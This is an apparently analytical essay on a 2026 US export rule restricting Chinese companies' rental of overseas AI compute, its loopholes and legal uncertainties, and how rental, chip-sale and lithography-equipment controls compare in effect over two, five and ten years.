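A limit of 760 H100s is far below what a frontier training run needs. If the chips ran at 40% of their maximum 16-bit speed, they would do about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. Going by Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Kimi K2.5, they would need more than seven months to train it. Reaching Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5 in 90 days would take about 21,000 H100s, 27 times the limit. BIS could have set the limit much higher if it had wanted to stop only the largest runs.

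Running models has no comparable minimum size. One chip may be enough for a small model, and each additional group of chips can run more copies. At the earlier ratio of copies to chips, 760 H100s could run about 1,100 AI researchers. A Chinese company that wants many more than that in one overseas data centre will therefore cross the threshold even if it never trains anything there. The same 760 chips could instead run 95 experiments at once if each needed eight chips, but they could not run the 1,000-chip experiments that Barnett's trend implies will be typical by 2028.

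The official text fits this interpretation. Its summary emphasises training, but its background section says the rule covers enough computing power for "training or running of advanced SI models". (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term the US government now uses instead of AI.)

Earlier restrictions on renting chips depended partly on what share of a data centre's business was Chinese. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS already required a licence if a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's compute. Nvidia told operators in November that 51% of their business had to come from companies outside China. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, a share-based limit could leave 49,000 chips for Chinese customers, while the new threshold leaves about 760 unless the operator gets a licence.

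### Ways to stay below the threshold

The limit applies to each data centre or linked group, so a Chinese company could try to rent 750 H100s at each of many independent sites. A hundred such sites would give it 75,000 chips. Chips spread out this way would be almost useless for a frontier training run but quite practical for running many copies of an AI researcher.

BIS might treat those sites as linked if the company managed them as one system. But a separate operator at each site might not know about the others, and the company could assign work to each site without the sites sharing data directly. The weak point in the rule is therefore much more useful for running copies than for training. A million H100s would still require more than 1,300 sites, which would be expensive and hard to hide.

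AnJie Broad says the text also leaves unclear whether the threshold applies to each Chinese customer at a site or to all of them together. If it applies to each customer, ten companies could rent a total of 7,600 H100s from one data centre without a licence.

A third gap is that the rule covers only chips in BIS's advanced computing categories, and the H20 falls outside them on its published specifications. If BIS sticks to those categories, 10,000 H20s in an overseas data centre would not count towards the 12 million, even though they have more memory bandwidth than 10,000 H100s.

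The rule also doesn't cover data centres in the United States. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this, but for now a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia. American authorities could presumably monitor and stop such rentals more easily than rentals in Malaysia.

### The exception for recommender systems

No licence is needed if a data centre provides compute only for a "commercial recommender system" and the supplier reports the arrangement. The definition WilmerHale quotes covers tools that rank, filter or suggest products, services or content to users, but excludes any system that generates new content.

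The exception could be very large. DayOne, which runs the two biggest sites in Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from one technology company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks this company is probably ByteDance. Recommending videos takes a great deal of compute, so a large share of this use may be genuine. But the same chips can run language models, and to tell the two uses apart, an inspector would need to know what software the chips run from day to day. Chris McGuire, a former US official, warned that a broad interpretation "could become a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through."

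### The change for chip factories

A Chinese company can also design its own chip and have a foreign factory, or foundry, make it. Such a chip could combine modest arithmetic speed with fast memory, which suits running models better than training them.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required foundries and chip-packaging companies to check what they were making. BIS presumes that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. The manufacturer could do this in several ways, including one that ChinaTalk describes as self-certification. The November 2026 rule removes some of these options for designers from countries that need a licence for AI chips, so more of their orders have to go through BIS.

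ChinaTalk reports, citing the *Financial Times*, that TSMC and Samsung have begun pausing shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi. ChinaTalk expects BIS to approve most phone chips eventually but is less sure about data-centre chips. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many AI chips Chinese companies obtained this way, so the effect on China's total is unknown. Holland & Knight notes that the change also affects Israeli designers, who can no longer qualify as "authorized" and face immediate disruption unless they already have a separate approval.

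### How much the rule could achieve

ChinaTalk's latest estimate is that China would lose about a fifth of its compute if the November rule stopped all its overseas rentals. With a duplication exponent of 0.5, cutting the number of AI researchers by a fifth would slow research by about 11%. If experiments also had to shrink, and the combined exponent were 0.75, research would slow by about 15%. China could lose more than a fifth of its capacity to run agents, because many of the rented chips are Nvidia's newest and have a lot of fast memory.

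The rule's low threshold means it would limit both training and running copies. It would probably limit training more, since rented chips are especially valuable for training and make up a third of the compute China can use for frontier training runs. Copies could still run within China on Huawei processors, H20s and smuggled chips.

All of this depends on enforcement. ChinaTalk calls the rule's reach the largest unknown in its model and attributes about half the spread in the results to it. BIS expects about 100 additional licence applications a year and has not said what factors will decide them. If it approves most of them, Chinese companies may keep much of their rented compute.

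The politics also raise doubts. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, although BIS, part of the Commerce Department, has to enforce it. WilmerHale sees this as a sign of disagreement within the government. ChinaTalk reports that President Trump pressured Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang as chief executive a week after BIS issued the rule, and it considers enforcement uncertain as a result.

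Companies may also challenge the rule in court. BIS had previously advised that its export regulations didn't cover providing computing power as a service, because the provider doesn't send the customer any hardware, software or technology. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it explicit authority over such services, but Congress never passed the bill. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited some of these arrangements. WilmerHale thinks it is unclear whether existing law lets BIS impose every part of the new rule. BIS's legal authority is probably strongest over new shipments of chips, which it has always regulated, and weakest over services from chips that a foreign company already owns.

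## How the time left changes the ranking of controls

Ending all of China's overseas compute rentals would cut its compute by about a fifth within months. A ban on selling it chipmaking machines might eventually cut its compute by much more, but very little of that reduction would come before about 2030. The choice between such controls depends on when AI systems take over AI research.

### Stocks and flows

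The chips a country can use are a stock, and the chips it buys or makes each year are a flow that adds to the stock. Export controls reduce the flow but don't remove chips the country already has, so its stock keeps growing, only more slowly.

Ending a rental takes chips out of use immediately, because the owner can cut off the customer's access. The November rule can therefore do more than a ban on new sales, because it also covers chips already installed abroad.

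Controls on chipmaking equipment take much longer to work. They limit how many machines a country can add to its factories, which limits how many chips it can make and therefore how fast its stock of chips grows.

Nick Brown, a co-founder of the think tank Center for Technology and Statecraft, describes the same difference in terms of leverage in an October 2026 ChinaTalk interview, *The Lithography Lever*. He says the United States can cut off access to rented chips at any time. It has leverage over exported chips until it lets them go, and very little over chips that China makes with its own supply chain.

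Export controls reduce a country's stock of compute by more the longer they are in force. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and adds 60 a year, importing 40 and making 20. If export controls end all the imports, its stock after one year is 120 instead of 160, or 25% lower. After three years it is 160 instead of 280, or 43% lower.

If the country rents a fifth of its 100 units abroad and loses access to them, its stock falls by 20% at once. The ban on imports takes almost nine months to have as large an effect. An equipment control that takes four years to affect chip production changes nothing in that time.

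How long the loss of rented chips lasts depends on whether the country's rentals would have grown. If it would have kept renting 20 units, its stock is only 7% lower after three years, because the rest has grown so much. If its rentals would have grown as fast as the rest of its stock, its stock stays 20% lower.

With a duplication exponent (λ) of 0.5, a country that loses 25% of its AI researchers does research 13% more slowly, since 0.75^0.5 is about 0.87. A 43% loss slows it by 24%. If the country also has to cut its experiments, and the combined exponent is 0.75, the 25% loss slows research by 19%.

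Losing compute early also reduces research more than losing the same amount later. Over the first year, the import ban reduces the compute available for research by 15%, and the end of renting reduces it by 20%. Over two years, the import ban reduces it by 25% and the end of renting by 20%.

The example probably understates how quickly a complete ban on imports would work, because AI chip stocks have been growing faster than it assumes. The world's total grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If the country's stock grew at that rate and it imported two-thirds of its new chips, a ban would leave its stock 41% lower after one year than it would be without one, instead of 25% lower. But the United States already restricts most sales of advanced chips to China, so a stricter rule could stop only the chips that still get through, mainly by licensed sale or smuggling.

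### Whether chip controls come too late

In a 2025 debate over chip policy, one critic argued that if timelines are short, controls come too late. Companies need years to plan and build chip factories, so policies on chip production can do little to change who has the chips before 2028. The critic also thought that if AI develops slowly, a country's gains will depend more on how widely it uses AI than on who makes the chips.

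A researcher who studies export controls replied that this argument treated controls with very different lead times alike. A developer needs about 6 to 12 months to buy and install chips, and another 6 to 18 months to develop a model with them. A change in chip controls in 2025 could therefore affect Chinese models from about 2027. Equipment controls would affect chip production in the late 2020s and AI models a year or two later, around 2030. Most other controls, such as those on high-bandwidth memory, probably have lead times in between.

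The critic accepted these dates and conceded that controls on finished chips were likely to matter. The critic also backed away from an earlier assumption that Chinese companies could easily rent whatever chips they couldn't buy. But the critic still objected to equipment controls, because a policy that only begins to affect models in 2030 is of little use to anyone who expects AI to transform research by 2029 or 2030.

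Automated AI research somewhat strengthens the case for chip controls. The estimate of one to two years includes time to develop a new model. A company that already has a suitable model can run more copies of it as soon as it installs more chips, so within 6 to 12 months a ban on chip sales could start to limit how many copies it can run for research.

Controls on renting work even faster. The November rule had effects almost immediately, despite its 90-day grace period. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that bankers were already reconsidering loans to Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that planned to buy Nvidia chips and provide the computing power to ByteDance.

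Chinese companies are also looking for ways around the rule, including renting computing power in the United States and Europe through local firms with no obvious ties to China. People in the industry told the newspaper that such arrangements would be risky and that clusters big enough for training would be hard to find. A company that only wants to run copies of a model has less need for clusters that large.

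### ChinaTalk's estimate of the delay

ChinaTalk's model estimates how many months later China's compute reaches a given level because of the November rule. It counts only installed compute that Chinese companies own or rent in clusters of more than 2,000 chips.

ChinaTalk's headline result is a delay of about six months. The delay depends mainly on how much of China's rented compute the rule stops. In the model, each additional 10 percentage points stopped adds slightly more than a month of delay by the end of 2028. If the headline figure is for the same date, it implies that the rule stops a little over half of China's rented compute. Stopping all of it would cause a delay of ten months or more.

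The same percentage loss causes a shorter delay when the stock is growing quickly. If a stock multiplies by g each year and a control removes a share f of it, the delay is:

delay in years = ln(1/(1−f)) ÷ ln g

A country that loses a fifth of its compute falls behind by nearly six months if its stock is growing 60% a year, but by less than three months if its stock is growing 2.6-fold a year.

The formula also suggests that ChinaTalk's estimate is too high for the total compute that could run AI researchers. Rented chips make up a third of China's compute in large clusters but only a fifth of its total compute. If large-cluster compute and total compute grow at the same rate, losing all the rented chips would delay the total by only a little over half as long as it would delay the large clusters.

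ChinaTalk warns that delaying China's compute does not delay its AI capability by the same amount, since Chinese developers can narrow the gap by copying, distilling or stealing American work. They would still need chips to run the resulting models at scale, so the estimate is a better guide to how much AI China can run than to how good its best model will be.

### Why equipment controls take years

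Chip factories use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, a process called lithography. The Dutch company ASML makes most of the advanced lithography machines. Its best machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Netherlands has never allowed their sale to China. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The more advanced DUV machines, called immersion machines, can still make AI chips if a factory exposes the same layer several times.

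The Netherlands restricted sales of the best DUV machines in 2023, but Chinese companies can still buy less advanced ones. Ball (2025), of the Foundation for American Innovation, testified to the US House of Representatives that China depends on ASML's immersion machines for all its advanced AI chips and the high-bandwidth memory used with them.

The ban on EUV machines shows how much an equipment control can achieve if a government starts early enough. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) argues that without the ban, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and probably become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. Howard Lutnick told Congress in 2025 that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips that year, while China had reportedly imported about a million of Nvidia's less powerful chips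 legally in 2024. The shortage of Chinese chips is hard to explain without the equipment controls, though nobody can know how well SMIC would have done with EUV machines.

According to the same article, controls on finished chips had not stopped Chinese companies from producing competitive models by mid-2025, although they may have made it harder to run those models at scale. DeepSeek had to restrict access to its R1 model after releasing it, presumably because the company didn't have enough inference compute.

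In the ChinaTalk interview, Brown also estimates that with the lithography machines it already has, China's production would be only about a tenth of America's through 2035, even if Chinese companies learn to make the other main chipmaking tools and use every lithography machine for AI chips. But China imported about 90 immersion lithography machines a year in 2024 and 2025. If imports continue at that rate, Brown thinks China could come close to American production within ten years, provided that American growth slows and China prioritizes AI.

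*The Lithography Loophole* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) seems to treat the existing machines as a bigger problem, predicting that they will almost certainly be able to make millions of high-end chips. Both assessments could be right, since a few million chips a year might still be only a tenth of American production. By the earlier estimate, even a million H100-equivalents could run about 1.45 million AI researchers. A ban on new machines is therefore unlikely to prevent China from having a large automated research staff in the 2030s, but it could keep that staff much smaller than America's.

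The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would ban sales of immersion machines to China. The Senate's version would also stop ASML from servicing machines that China already has, as AEI recommends. As of early December 2026, Congress had not decided whether to add the Act to the annual defence bill.

A ban on sales would have little immediate effect, because Chinese companies have bought machines in advance. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. But without ASML's maintenance, Chinese factories' yields (the share of chips on a wafer that work) would begin to fall within 12 to 18 months. Yields are already only about 40% for the advanced chips they make on these older machines, compared with the usual 80%.

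A ban on servicing works sooner than a ban on sales because it affects machines already in use. It would still reduce the stock of chips only gradually. In the example, if the country's own production fell by half after 18 months, its stock after three years would be only 5% lower.

*Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) links support for the MATCH Act to a feeling in Washington that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) is right around the corner. If it is that close, a ban on selling lithography machines is one of the least useful controls available. Brown's case for the bill is more consistent, because he wants to preserve the American lead into the 2030s.

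### Whether controls speed up China's own chip industry

Many critics argue that equipment controls encourage China to make the machines itself. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* makes this argument against the MATCH Act. It cites an estimate by the broker Bernstein that Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026. The bill would also reduce Western toolmakers' research budgets. China provided 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and some other companies depend on China even more.

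A ban on servicing could also help a Chinese company make its own machines. @lithos_graphein told the newspaper that ASML's machines in China would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, which hopes to make its own. The company could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data.

The increase in Chinese suppliers' share is evidence for the objection, but it doesn't show how much the controls contributed. China was already trying to become self-sufficient in chips. The figure also covers every kind of tool, and lithography is the hardest to replace. CSET's *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage*, a 2019 brief from a Georgetown University research centre, predicted that China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade. Seven years later, the forecast still looks reasonable. Brown doesn't expect China to make enough suitable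 DUV machines to expand its AI chip production much before the 2030s.

Such forecasts could be wrong if China finds another way to make advanced chips. CSIS thinks China will probably look for methods that avoid the usual progression from DUV to EUV machines, which would make ASML's history a poor guide to how long China needs.

The harm from encouraging Chinese toolmakers would therefore come mostly in the 2030s. It hardly matters to a government that expects automated AI research within two years, and it is probably still small over five years. Over ten years, it could be large enough to make the controls counterproductive.

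Controls on chips and renting also encourage Chinese companies to switch to Chinese hardware, and this could happen sooner. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but that the switch could make China less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. DeepSeek is already training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips, according to people who spoke to Hindustan Times.

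If V5 succeeds, other developers will have more reason to buy from Huawei. But as in the dispute over the H20, extra demand can't help Huawei much while it is short of equipment and memory. Equipment controls therefore reduce one of the main drawbacks of restricting chip sales, at least until China can make the equipment itself.

### Ranking the controls at two, five and ten years

The example needs two more assumptions to compare the controls over ten years. The first is that an equipment control would keep the country's own chip production at 20 units a year, when it would otherwise rise to 80 from the fifth year onwards. The second is that the country's rentals would stay at a fifth of its stock. The table shows how much smaller the stock would be under each control.

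| Control | After two years | After five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending rentals | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Ending imports | 36% | 43% | 38% |
| Limiting equipment | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Ending imports and limiting equipment | 36% | 57% | 72% |

If AI research is likely to be automated within two years, ending rentals ranks first. Ending imports has a larger effect in the table, but the United States has already stopped much of that trade, while large-scale renting was mostly unrestricted until November 2026. Stopping the remaining sales and smuggling ranks second. Controls on high-bandwidth memory would have a smaller effect in that time, and new equipment controls would have almost none.

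With five years left, limits on chip sales and smuggling matter most, because several years of new chips would make up most of the stock. Rentals still need limits, or Chinese companies could rent the chips they can't import. Memory controls become much more important because China would depend on its own production for more of its supply. A ban on servicing lithography machines could also matter by then, but a ban on selling them would only be starting to have an effect.

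At ten years, equipment controls rank first. In the table they reduce the stock slightly less than an import ban does, but Brown's estimates suggest that China's production could grow much more than the example assumes. Without equipment controls, an import ban would become less useful as China made more of its own chips. Together the two controls reduce the stock by 72%, which would slow research by almost half if λ is 0.5.

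A government that is unsure about timelines has to choose controls before it knows which ranking applies. If it needs equipment controls to work in the early 2030s, it has to adopt them in the next few years, because each machine China imports can make chips for a long time. The case for adopting them soon is weaker for someone who expects automated research by 2028, especially if a dispute with the Netherlands would make it harder to get help in curbing smuggling and rentals.

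The two-year ranking could change if BIS approves most applications to rent chips to Chinese companies, because action against smuggling would then probably reduce China's compute more than the November rule would. It could also change if China has many idle chips it could use instead. AI Frontiers cites media reports from 2025 that as many as 80% of China's AI chips may have been unused, although many of the data centres involved seemed too unreliable to run models at scale.

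The five-year ranking depends on how many foreign chips China would buy if it could. If the Chinese government kept discouraging imports, a US limit on legal sales would make little difference, and controls on memory and servicing would matter more.

At ten years, the ranking depends mostly on when China can make its own lithography machines. If it could make good immersion machines in large numbers by 2030, a ban on foreign ones would no longer limit its chip production. If the import ban alone led the country in the example to make twice as many chips in years six to ten as it otherwise would have, its stock by the end of year ten would be as large as if the import ban had never existed.
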